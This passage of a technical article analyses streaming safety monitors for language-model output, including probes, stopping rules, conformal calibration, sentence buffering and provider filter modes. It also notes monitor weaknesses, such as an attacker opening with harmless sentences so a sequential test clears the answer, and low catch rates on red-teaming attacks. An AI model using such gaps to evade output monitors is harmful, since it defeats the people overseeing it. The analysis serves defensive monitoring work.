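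If a model doesn't write down its reasoning, a monitor that reads text has to wait for the answer. The result makes short, innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that the model has considered nothing else. It doesn't mean that models have stopped writing out their reasoning, though, and answering a harmful request may not take much reasoning. A probe can still read the model's activations, which are computed whether or not the model writes down its reasoning. But Chan and colleagues trained their probe on models that reason in writing, so it would need new tests on models that don't.

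### The price of using activations

Only whoever runs a model can read its activations. A company that buys access to someone else's model normally gets only text and perhaps some token probabilities, so it has to rely on a monitor like StreamGuard or on whatever checks the provider runs.

A probe also works only with the model it was built for, since another model's activations encode information differently. Lin and colleagues have to choose layers and train PGuard again for every new model, even one from the same family, and they also set new thresholds. For answers about theft, fraud and similar crimes, the threshold for the gated version ranged from 21% to 63% across four models, so a score of 40% would have raised an alarm on only some of them.

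Training Kelp took about an hour on 9,000 examples, and Chan and colleagues' probe outperformed text monitors after training on only 100. Collecting and labelling the new model's answers takes longer, but a developer can partly avoid this by using answers from other models. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp for Qwen3-8B on answers from a larger model in the same family, it did almost as well as with Qwen3-8B's own answers. Answers from a Llama model worked noticeably less well, and a mixture from several models narrowed the gap.

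A text monitor costs more to run than a probe, but one monitor can serve many models and stay in place when a company replaces the model behind its product. People can also check its alarms against the text it processed. A probe's alarm is harder to explain because the evidence is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers. A provider could still let customers use a probe's results without giving them the activations. PGuard, for example, attaches its risk scores to the response for the customer's software to handle.

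## Turning a stream of risk scores into a decision to stop

A monitor produces a stream of scores, whether it reads text or activations, and a developer has to choose a rule for when those scores halt an answer. The simplest rule is to halt the first time a score passes a threshold. The threshold has to be strict, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up

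Suppose a monitor has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each token of a harmless answer. The chance of no false alarms in 1,000 tokens is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90.5%, so the monitor halts about 9.5% of harmless answers of that length. To bring this down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate per token to about 0.001%.

*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the general formula for the risk of a false alarm when a program checks a series of texts for machine writing. If the program classifies each human text correctly with probability δ, its chance of wrongly flagging at least one of *T* human texts is 1 − δ<sup>*T*</sup>.

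Real errors aren't independent, but Gao (2026) notes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that *n* checks with a false alarm rate of *p* each give a total rate between *p* and *np*, however the errors depend on one another. For 1,000 checks at 0.01%, that is between 0.01% and 10%. The total is 0.01% if the monitor misreads every token of one answer in 10,000 and makes no other mistakes, and 10% if no answer ever contains more than one mistake.

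The total also depends on whether the developer counts answers or conversations. If a monitor halts 1% of harmless answers, and a false halt ends the whole conversation, about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 answers will end early, again assuming independence. Gao recommends choosing the unit before choosing a threshold.

Requiring several alarms before halting, as the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream do, helps less when errors cluster. Suppose errors always come in runs of five flagged tokens, perhaps because one ambiguous phrase affects several scores in a row. If 0.01% of tokens are still flagged, a run begins about once every 50,000 tokens. The table gives the share of harmless 1,000-token answers that the monitor would halt in each case.

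| Rule for halting | Independent errors | Runs of five |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged token | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| Two flagged tokens in a row | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| Four flagged tokens in total | 0.0004% | 2.0% |

With runs of five, the two stricter rules do no better than the first. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of neighbouring tokens in a monitor for made-up claims. When scores are this strongly correlated, a second alarm straight after the first adds little evidence.

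### When a halt is worth its cost

A developer can also choose the threshold by comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Let *r* be the risk that the answer is harmful, *c* the cost of halting a harmless answer, and *h* the harm that a halt would still prevent if the answer is harmful. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*c*, and letting the answer finish has an expected cost of *rh*. Halting is therefore better when *rh* > (1 − *r*)*c*, which rearranges to

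$$r>\frac{c}{c+h}$$

If a harmful answer does nine times as much damage as a false halt, the threshold for halting is a 10% risk of harm. If it does 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two are equally bad. Only the ratio matters, so a company doesn't have to measure the damage from each mistake separately. But any threshold it sets implies a ratio, even if nobody writes it down.

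The harm *h* is only the harm that a halt can still prevent, so it shrinks as the user reads more of a harmful answer. The threshold should therefore rise as the answer goes on. Once the user has read both chemicals in the floor cleaner recipe, for instance, a halt withholds little more than the instruction to mix them.

The rule also works only if *r* is a real probability for the service in question. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers may return 99% for an answer. If only one answer in 10,000 on the service is harmful, the same evidence implies a risk of about 1%, because we must multiply the odds of 99 to 1 by starting odds of 1 to 9,999. Applying the rule to the raw score would cause far too many halts.

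### The value of one more sentence

Besides halting now or never halting, the monitor can read one more sentence and then decide. Suppose the risk is 30%, a false halt does 1 unit of harm, and the next sentence will show whether the answer is harmful. Let *w* be the harm this sentence does by itself if the answer is harmful.

Halting now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Waiting causes no loss if the answer turns out harmless. If it turns out harmful, the user has read one more sentence before the halt, which is a loss of *w*, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.3*w*. Waiting is better if 0.3*w* is less than 0.7, or *w* is below about 2.3.

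In general, waiting for a decisive sentence is better when *r* is below *c*/(*c* + *w*). This is the same threshold as before, with the harm of one sentence in place of the harm of the whole remaining answer. The rest of the harm is excluded because halting after the next sentence would still prevent it.

The two thresholds can be far apart. If the rest of the answer would do 20 units of harm, the first rule halts at any risk above about 5%. But if the next sentence accounts for only one of those units, waiting at a risk of 30% has an expected loss of 0.3, less than half that of halting now. In the floor cleaner example, waiting is a bad idea after the sentence about bleach, because the next one contains almost all the harm. If the service holds that next sentence in a buffer until the check is done, *w* is zero and waiting only delays the answer.

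Most sentences settle less than this. The general problem, called optimal stopping, is to choose at every step between halting and reading on, given what later steps may reveal. Let *V<sub>t</sub>* be the lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards and *w<sub>t</sub>* the harm that the next sentence does if the answer is harmful. Then

$$V_t=\min\big\{(1-r_t)\,c,\;\; r_t\,w_t+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}]\big\}$$

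The first term is the loss from halting and the second is the loss from reading on. *V* is zero at the end of the answer, so the developer can work backwards from there.

Suppose the risk is again 30%, a false halt does 1 unit of harm, and two sentences remain. If the answer is harmful, the first sentence does 0.5 units of harm and the second does 4. The first sentence has a 40% chance of raising the risk to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%.

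- At 60%, halting costs 0.4 and reading on costs 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so it is better to halt.
- At 10%, halting costs 0.9 and reading on costs 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so it is better to read on.

The expected loss after the first sentence is 0.4 in both cases. Adding 0.3 × 0.5 for the harm of that sentence gives 0.55 for waiting, compared with 0.7 for halting now and 1.35 for never halting.

For this calculation, the developer must know how the risk is likely to move, and usually has to learn that from data. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, trained such a rule for support chats and agents' tasks that may be failing. Its objective rewards correct alerts and penalizes each step of delay, and an operator can change the balance without retraining. The rule uses the current text and the position in the conversation as well as the risk score. On a combined measure of accuracy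 and earliness, it did 3% to 42% better than two earlier kinds of learned rule, one of which works backwards from the end as in the example. The researchers also found that a plain threshold on the score already gave strong results.

Waiting helped in their data because the evidence came late. Three language models rated each turn of the failed conversations, and only 5% to 11% of turns, depending on the dataset, were highly relevant to the failure. The first such turn came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through the conversation. Harmful answers seem to show evidence earlier. In the timing test built for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the first unsafe sentence was usually the opening one, so waiting would often gain little.

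### Wald's test and the search for a change

Statisticians studied the same trade-off between speed and certainty long before language models existed. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Abraham Wald described a test that takes observations one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough for either of two hypotheses.

Suppose that a classifier flags 60% of the sentences in harmful answers and 5% of those in harmless ones. A flagged sentence is then 12 times as likely in a harmful answer. An unflagged one is 0.42 times as likely, since 40% divided by 95% is 0.42. Wald's test starts at 1 and multiplies by the appropriate factor after each sentence:

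$$\Lambda_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(s_i)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(s_i)}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's result for sentence *i*. For a false alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, the test halts the answer when this ratio reaches about (1 − β)/α and clears it when the ratio falls to about β/(1 − α). With α at 1% and β at 5%, these limits are 95 and 0.05. If the first two sentences are flagged, the ratio is 144 and the test halts the answer. If the first four are unflagged, the ratio is 0.03, so the test clears the answer and stops checking.

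Wald's test assumes that the developer knows both sets of probabilities, that sentences are independent once the type of answer is known, and that a harmful answer is equally suspicious throughout. Under these conditions, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Language models' answers violate the last condition badly. An attacker could ask for four harmless sentences first, and the monitor would clear the answer before the harm began. Even a version that never clears an answer would react slowly. After ten unflagged sentences, the ratio is so low that it would take six flagged sentences in a row to raise it to 95.

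Quickest change detection replaces this condition with a different one. It assumes that the observations follow one distribution until some unknown moment and another from then on, and tries to raise an alarm soon after the change. Its standard method, CUSUM, adds up the logarithms of the same ratios but never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log\frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(s_t)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(s_t)}\right)$$

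An alarm goes off when *S<sub>t</sub>* reaches a chosen limit. If the limit is the logarithm of 95, two flagged sentences in a row are enough, no matter how many unflagged ones came before. But this means a harmless opening no longer protects an answer from false alarms. In this example, two chance flags in a row would halt an answer every few hundred harmless sentences.

Since CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on any endless stream, statisticians measure the average number of observations before one occurs, γ. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when γ is large, the average delay after a change can't be much less than

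$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

where *D* is the average amount that each observation after the change adds to the sum of log ratios. This result assumes independent observations before and after the change.

Itkin applied it to hallucinations, false or unsupported claims that a model presents as fact. Itkin estimated *D* at about 3.5 from the 33 measurements per token that the detectors used. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, this makes the shortest possible delay about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector, a small neural network whose scores went through a version of CUSUM, caught only 24% of the hallucinations. It took 11.5 tokens to catch those, about the length of an average hallucinated passage.

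Even this weak result depends on a very loose limit on false alarms. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so a limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens allows more than one per harmless answer. Itkin points out that limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require a per-token limit about 120 times stricter, and the detectors would presumably catch even less.

In the same experiment, improving the scores reduced the delay more than adding them up did. A simple classifier that judged each token alone had a delay of 30.8 tokens. A more flexible one, also judging each token alone, had a delay of 17.9, and applying CUSUM to its scores cut that by another 4.5. These delays aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the detectors caught different shares of the hallucinations.

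### Setting the threshold from whole answers

A company may be unable to agree on the cost of a harmful answer but still want a firm limit, such as halting no more than 1% of harmless answers. The cost rule doesn't provide one, even when the risks are perfectly calibrated, as an example adapted from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows. Of 100,000 attempts at a task, 99,000 have a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 have a 50% chance. If every attempt with a chance of success below 1% is halted, 99.5% of the halts are correct, but they include 495 of the 995 attempts that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

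Conformal risk control sets such a limit directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the general method, and Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a paper from July, applied it to halting. Their monitor gives each step a safety score and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the developer replays *n* harmless answers that the monitor hasn't seen in training. For each possible λ, *R*(λ) is the share of these answers on which the monitor would raise an alarm at any point. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies a slightly tightened version of the target ε:

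$$\hat\lambda=\max\left\{\lambda:\frac{n}{n+1}R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

If the monitor would flag *k* of the *n* answers, the condition is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε. With 999 harmless answers and a target of 1%, *k* + 1 can be at most 10, so the monitor may flag at most nine answers. With a target of 0.05%, 1/(*n* + 1) must be at most 0.0005 even if the monitor flags none, so the developer must collect at least 1,999 harmless answers.

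To prove this, we take the lowest safety score in each of the 999 answers and set the threshold at the tenth lowest of these. A new harmless answer raises a false alarm only if its own lowest score is below that threshold, which puts it among the ten lowest of all 1,000 answers. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

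Counting each answer once, by its highest risk score, solves the problem of repeated checks. It doesn't matter whether the answer had 50 checks or 5,000, or how strongly the scores were correlated.

However, the 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 answers the developer might have collected. The real false alarm rate for a particular set is typically between about 0.7% and 1.3%, and it is above 1% for nearly half of sets. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the target for all but a chosen fraction of sets. If that fraction is 5%, an exact binomial calculation would allow at most four flagged answers out of 999 instead of nine. The stricter version also needs a larger set. Gao gives the minimum size for a target rate ε as ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε), which is 299 harmless answers for a 1% target and about 6,000 for 0.05%.

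The method can control the average of any bounded loss that only moves in one direction as the threshold changes, not just false alarms. For instance, a company could use it to limit the average share of a harmful answer that users read before the halt, since a more sensitive threshold never increases that share. It doesn't work unmodified for the combined loss from false halts and missed harm, which may fall and then rise as the threshold becomes more sensitive. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely for losses like that.

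### e-valuator's sequential test

Sadhuka and colleagues take an approach closer to Wald's. Their method, e-valuator, watches an agent or reasoning model work through a task and tries to identify attempts that will end in a wrong answer. Another model, the verifier, scores each step. After *t* steps, e-valuator calculates

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{succeed}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

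which is how much more likely the whole sequence of scores is in a failing attempt than in a successful one. Because it uses the whole sequence together, it doesn't need Wald's assumption that observations are independent. It also has no lower limit at which it clears an attempt.

In a successful attempt, *M<sub>t</sub>* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which also implies that halting when *M<sub>t</sub>* reaches 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, however many steps there are. If the ratio is exact, no calibration set is needed. Among all tests with this fair-game guarantee, the ratio also has the fastest-growing average logarithm in failing attempts.

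The exact ratio is unknown, so e-valuator estimates it with a separate classifier for each step. The classifier uses the scores so far to estimate the probability that the attempt will fail, and e-valuator divides the resulting odds of failure by the odds before the attempt began. If 20% of attempts fail overall and the classifier estimates a 60% chance of failure, the odds have risen from 0.25 to 1.5, so *M<sub>t</sub>* is 6.

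Estimation errors can break the guarantee. A version of the fixed 1/α threshold exceeded its targets on two of three datasets. The main version of e-valuator therefore replays successful attempts that it hasn't used for training, counts each by its worst moment (its highest *M<sub>t</sub>*), and sets the threshold from those values.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six datasets of mathematics problems and general questions. The table gives results for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, with a target false alarm rate of 40%. That rate is far too high for halting a chatbot, but it makes the differences easy to see.

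| | False alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, threshold not calibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| e-valuator, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

The calibrated threshold on the raw score stayed far below its target, possibly because the verifier wrote its probabilities as text and used only a few round numbers. If so, no available threshold may have come close to 40%, and e-valuator's advantage would come partly from its finer scores. On the MATH dataset, with a target of 30%, e-valuator also stopped failing attempts sooner, after 5.5 steps on average compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

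### Comparing the two methods

Schirmer and colleagues got a different result when they compared e-valuator with their single calibrated threshold on three kinds of data. Both methods used the same scores and calibration answers.

| | MATH | FineHarm | Red-teaming conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor should catch | wrong solutions | harmful answers | successful attacks |
| One step | a reasoning step | a token | a turn |
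| Source of the scores | a model that grades mathematical steps | Streaming Content Monitor | Llama Guard |
| Caught the most | e-valuator with the fixed threshold, at low targets | single threshold | e-valuator with the calibrated threshold |
| Raised alarms earliest | single threshold | single threshold | single threshold |

The MATH solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right about 90% of the time, and an older Mistral model, which was right 26% of the time. All the methods kept to their false alarm targets except e-valuator with the fixed 1/α threshold, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Those extra false alarms partly explain the high share of wrong solutions it caught there. With calibrated thresholds, e-valuator and the stricter single-threshold method caught about the same share of wrong solutions. The single-threshold method raised its alarms about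 halfway through a solution, much earlier than e-valuator.

The delay figures cover only the failures each method caught. A method that catches extra failures near the end will have a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the rest. This could explain part of e-valuator's disadvantage on MATH, where it caught more failures.

The two papers also used different verifiers. On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues used one with poorly calibrated probabilities, which may have left more for e-valuator's extra classifiers to correct. A single threshold needs less data and almost no computation, so it seems the better starting point when the scores are already good. But it treats a given score the same way at every step, which may be a disadvantage if scores drift during an answer.

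The risk scores mattered more than the method used to decide when to stop. Both methods caught nearly all the harmful answers in FineHarm, where the scores came from a monitor trained on that dataset. In the red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to make a model misbehave, no method caught as many as 80% of the successful attacks. On MATH, with a false alarm target of about 30%, Schirmer and colleagues caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions using scores from a grading model, but only about 50% using Mistral's own token probabilities.

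FineHarm is the most relevant of the three tests for halting an answer midway, because the red-teaming test checks only between turns and mathematical mistakes may develop differently from harm. But FineHarm's prompts reveal so much about its answers that the near-perfect catch rate probably wouldn't carry over to a public service.

### When the guarantee doesn't hold

Conformal risk control and e-valuator's calibrated threshold both assume that answers on the live service resemble those in the calibration set. A new model version, a new group of users or seasonal changes in what people ask could break this assumption, and neither method's formula detects this.

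Gao tested how well such a threshold carries over to new tasks, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Gao set thresholds on 100 harmless cases, targeting a false alarm rate of 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them to new tasks with the same model and software. The three main monitors had false alarm rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the original 100, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%.

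An overall false-alarm rate that meets its target can also hide large differences between groups of cases. With a 5% target, the text-only AgentDojo monitor raised two false alarms in 75 harmless cases, both among the 14 that involved Slack, a workplace chat program. Two alarms are too few to prove that the monitor was worse on Slack, but a larger gap is possible. A company could halt only 1% of harmless answers overall and still halt 10% of those about medicine.

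Limiting false alarms doesn't limit misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm meets every false alarm target. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor usually scored unsafe attempts higher than safe ones, but it caught none of 38 unsafe attempts once its threshold had to meet a 5% false alarm target. A few safe attempts scored so high that the threshold meeting this target was above the score of every unsafe attempt.

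A developer can limit misses instead by applying the same formula to harmful answers. With 199 harmful calibration answers and a target of 5%, the monitor may miss at most nine of them. For safety scores, the limit on false alarms sets the highest acceptable threshold and the limit on misses sets the lowest. If the lowest is above the highest, no single threshold meets both targets, and the developer needs a better monitor or looser targets.

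An attacker can also break the limit on misses more easily than the limit on false alarms, because calibrating on last month's jailbreaks doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold for new ones. The limit on false alarms depends only on harmless answers, so new attacks don't affect it much, although changes in ordinary users' behaviour still can.

Other stopping rules can guarantee less than they seem to. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a rule that saves computation by ending an answer once the model has written enough. The rule limits the chance of stopping too soon, as measured using the model's token probabilities, but not the chance that the answer is wrong. Even with an added check for correctness, 10.9% of the stopped answers were incorrect.

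### When harmful answers are rare

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful answers with a false alarm rate of 0.05%. Out of a million answers, the monitor halts 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its halts are correct.

A false alarm rate of 0.05% is realistic, since Anthropic's system with a linear probe flagged 0.05% of all traffic in its month-long test, including any correct alarms. With a 1% false alarm rate, a good result on most benchmarks in this field, fewer than one halt in 100 would be correct. For half of the halts to be correct, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0095%. Conformal risk control would then require more than 10,000 harmless calibration answers, even if the monitor flagged none of them.

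If 16% of halts are correct, there are about 5.3 false halts for each correct one, so halting is worthwhile overall if a correct halt prevents, on average, more than 5.3 times the harm a false one causes. That is probably true for instructions for making a weapon, but not for mild profanity. Even when halting is worthwhile overall, some individual halts may not be, because an answer that only just crosses the threshold may have a risk far below 16%. Under the rule that weighs these harms, such an answer would continue.

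## Holding text back, and what follows a halt

Halting a model prevents only the text it hasn't written yet. How much the user has already read depends on whether the service was holding text back. The way the service handles the halt also determines what the user can do next. Computer security researchers worked out the basic difference between stopping and holding back for ordinary programs, well before chatbots needed monitoring.

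### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that read a program's steps and terminate it just before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor knows only what the program has done so far, which limits the rules it can enforce in three ways:

1. The monitor reads one run at a time, so each run must keep or break the rule by itself. This excludes rules such as equal treatment of different customers.
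2. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if later steps would put things right, because the program might end before it takes those steps.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up in some bad prefix. A monitor that can only stop a program therefore enforces only safety properties.

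The rule that every claim must have a source by the end isn't a safety property. In the earlier bridge example, where the answer makes four claims in 60 tokens and gives their sources in another 20, the monitor would have to stop the model at the first claim or risk letting the answer end without sources.

Schneider notes that such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. One reason is that it can't prevent every violation. For instance, "no customer waits more than 30 seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program is terminated.

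Halting too often never breaks a safety property, because removing runs can't add a violation. A monitor that halted every answer at the first token would enforce "no recipe for poison gas" perfectly, so later work on enforcement usually sets two requirements. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call them soundness and transparency in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Soundness means that everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule, and it fails when the monitor misses a violation. Transparency means that runs that already obey the rule come out with their meaning unchanged, and it fails when the monitor raises a false alarm.

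### What a buffer adds

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker compared two kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can accept the program's next action or halt the program. An edit automaton can also insert actions, or suppress an action so that nobody outside sees it. It can suppress a doubtful series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then insert them all once the series turns out to be acceptable. Databases handle transactions similarly.

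A text buffer does this with words. For the bridge answer, it would hold the first 60 tokens, wait for the sources and release all 80 tokens together. If the model stopped at token 60, the user would see nothing. If each source came directly after its claim, the buffer could release the answer in four pieces.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "renewal" property. A property is reasonable if an algorithm can check it on any finite run and if doing nothing satisfies it, so that the monitor always has something permissible to output. It is a renewal property if an endless run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's prefixes do. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some others. If every run ends, the renewal condition doesn't matter, so an edit automaton can enforce every reasonable property.

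Because a language model's answers are finite, a long enough buffer could enforce any rule that software can check on a single answer. But the proof puts no limit on how long the monitor may hold text. If a rule depends on the last sentence, the buffer has to hold the whole answer, so the user loses the benefit of streaming. The proof also assumes that the monitor can decide whether a finite text obeys the rule, which a harm classifier can do only approximately.

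The program also has to be able to continue while the monitor holds its output. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. A monitor can't hold back the email and let the program continue as if it had been sent, because the reply depends on somebody receiving it. Within a single answer, a language model doesn't wait for the user to react, so a service can delay the text without affecting what the model writes next.

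Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by whether the monitor can only insert them, only suppress them, do both, or only observe them. A monitor can both insert and suppress text while it is in a buffer, but can only observe it once it is on the user's screen.

### SentGuard's one-sentence buffer

*SentGuard*, from June 2026, keeps the buffer short by checking one sentence while the model writes the next:

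1. The model's tokens go into a hidden buffer until punctuation marks the end of a sentence.
2. The monitor, a model with 4 billion parameters, reads the user's request and the answer up to that point. Meanwhile, the model starts on the next sentence, which also goes into the buffer.
3. If the monitor judges the text safe, the service releases the sentence.
4. If the monitor judges it unsafe, the service stops the model and discards everything in the buffer.

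The monitor can also return "uncertain", and each company decides whether that should stop the answer.

In the floor cleaner example, the user would see the sentences about the window and the bleach. The sentence about ammonia would reach the buffer, fail the check and never appear. By then, the model might have written a word or two of the sentence about mopping, and the service would discard those words too.

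The researchers trained the monitor on full conversations and then on conversations cut off at the end of a sentence. For harmful answers, they made more of these cuts around the first sentence that shows any harm. The table compares this monitor with four others, using averages over four public benchmarks. A harmless answer counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any sentence.

| | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | False alarms |
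|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, 4 billion parameters | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion (token level) | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion (whole answers) | 84.3% | 11.8% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion (whole answers) | 84.7% | 16.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion (whole answers) | 65.0% | 7.7% |

A fifth benchmark, StreamSafe, comes from the same researchers as the training data. Including it widens SentGuard's lead. SentGuard caught 89.8% of harmful StreamSafe answers within two sentences, while the token-level monitor caught 36.9%.

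It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from checking sentences instead of tokens. The monitors had different training data, and the paper doesn't test a token-level version of SentGuard. A version trained only on complete conversations caught 61.3% of harmful answers within two sentences on WildGuard's test set, compared with 88.7% for the full system. So training on unfinished answers matters, but the paper gives no false alarm rates for this comparison, and some of the gain could come from the full system flagging more text in general, harmful or not.

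The "two sentences" are counted from the start of the answer, not from the start of the harm. On WildGuard's test set, SentGuard raised its alarms after reading less than 5% of the answer on average, which suggests that the request itself often showed that the answer would be harmful.

SentGuard doesn't seem to classify finished text better than its rivals. It has the highest average F1 on complete answers, 88.7 against 88.5 for Qwen3Guard, but only because the average includes StreamSafe. On the four public benchmarks alone, Qwen3Guard averages 86.8 and SentGuard 86.2.

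### How long the user waits

In the paper's data, the average sentence-sized chunk has 10 tokens and the average check takes 36 milliseconds. Suppose the model writes 40 tokens a second. It finishes the first sentence after 0.25 seconds, and the user sees that sentence at 0.286 seconds, once it passes its check. Each later sentence also appears 36 milliseconds after the model finishes it, so a 16-sentence answer that takes 4 seconds to write is fully on screen after 4.036 seconds.

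In general, if the first sentence has *n* tokens, the model writes *v* tokens a second and a check takes *g* seconds, the user waits

$$\frac{n}{v}+g$$

for the first text, on top of the time the model needs to read the prompt. Without a buffer, the wait would be 1/*v*, or 0.025 seconds here. A 40-token opening sentence would raise the buffered wait to just over a second, which users would probably notice.

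The paper reports how much later the whole answer finishes, which doesn't show how long the user waits for the first sentence. SentGuard adds 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. Checking the complete answer before release also adds 36 milliseconds, but the user would see nothing for four seconds. Pausing the model during each of 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. These figures come from simulations using stored answers and an average check time, so delays might be longer on a busy server.

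The overlap works only while the model takes longer to write a sentence than the monitor takes to check one. For 10-token sentences, the limit is about 280 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, checks begin to queue, and the total delay rises to about 103 milliseconds. Long tables and blocks of code pose a different problem, because they may have no sentence endings for the software to detect.

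### The modes that providers offer

Large providers mostly let the developer choose between checking text before release and checking alongside it.

| Service and mode | When text reaches the user | What the user may see of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, default | in chunks, after the check | chunks that passed |
| Microsoft Azure, Asynchronous Filter | immediately | the harmful passage and up to about 1,000 more characters |
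| Amazon Bedrock, synchronous (default) | in chunks, after the check | chunks that passed |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | immediately | everything sent before the scan finds the problem |
| NVIDIA's guardrails, stream first (default) | immediately | everything sent before a check fails |

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and creative writing. The asynchronous warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The floor cleaner answer has 146 characters, so the user could read all of it before the warning arrived. In Microsoft's example, a user requests the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The words stream out one by one, and the first filter result covers nearly a thousand characters. The stream then ends because the filter has detected copyrighted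 text.

Microsoft now offers this mode to all customers, whereas in 2024 its *Content filtering* described it as a preview for approved customers only. Demand seems to come partly from complaints about the default. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, says that Azure's streaming is slow and arrives in big chunks, and that some users report fixing this by switching to the asynchronous filter. A developer who switches also gives up the check before the text is released.

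Developers can use asynchronous mode without showing users unchecked text. Azure's messages include a number, the "check offset", that marks how far the filter has read. An application could receive text immediately but display only the part before that point, in which case the developer would be buffering the text instead of Microsoft.

Amazon's service can also mask sensitive details, such as a phone number, instead of blocking the answer. AWS doesn't support this in asynchronous mode, as expected, since the service can't edit text it has already sent. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, a tool for a website-building system, edits text as it streams. It passes text through until it reaches a start marker, replaces everything up to the stop marker with a safe message, and then resumes, so the user loses only the marked passage. However, something has to put the markers in the text,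 which works for a model's private reasoning but not for harm that nobody expected.

NVIDIA's defaults favour speed. Its *Working with Streaming Output* gives a chunk size of 200 tokens for each check and a context size of 50 tokens carried over from the previous check. It also lists "stream first" as the default. In this mode, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the checks run in parallel and abort the stream if one fails. An alternative mode buffers the text first.

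A monitor needs the carried-over context to detect harm that spans two chunks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives 50 characters as the default interval between checks for some agents on Amazon's service. In the floor cleaner recipe, "bleach" to "ammonia" takes up 52 characters, so no 50-character chunk could contain both words.

A system that buffers text also needs a rule for when the filter fails. On Azure, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response contains an error message to that effect, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Developers who need every answer checked have to look for this message and withhold the text themselves.

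### The signal that an answer was halted

A halted answer can look like a finished one. On Anthropic's interface, a refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means success, so software that only counts errors will miss it. The developer has to check the stop reason. Anthropic also returns the category of the violation, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. Azure marks the end of a filtered stream with the reason "content_filter".

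An application that ignores these signals presents the fragment as the complete answer. A user who saw only the health chatbot's false opening sentence about antibiotics wouldn't know that anything was missing.

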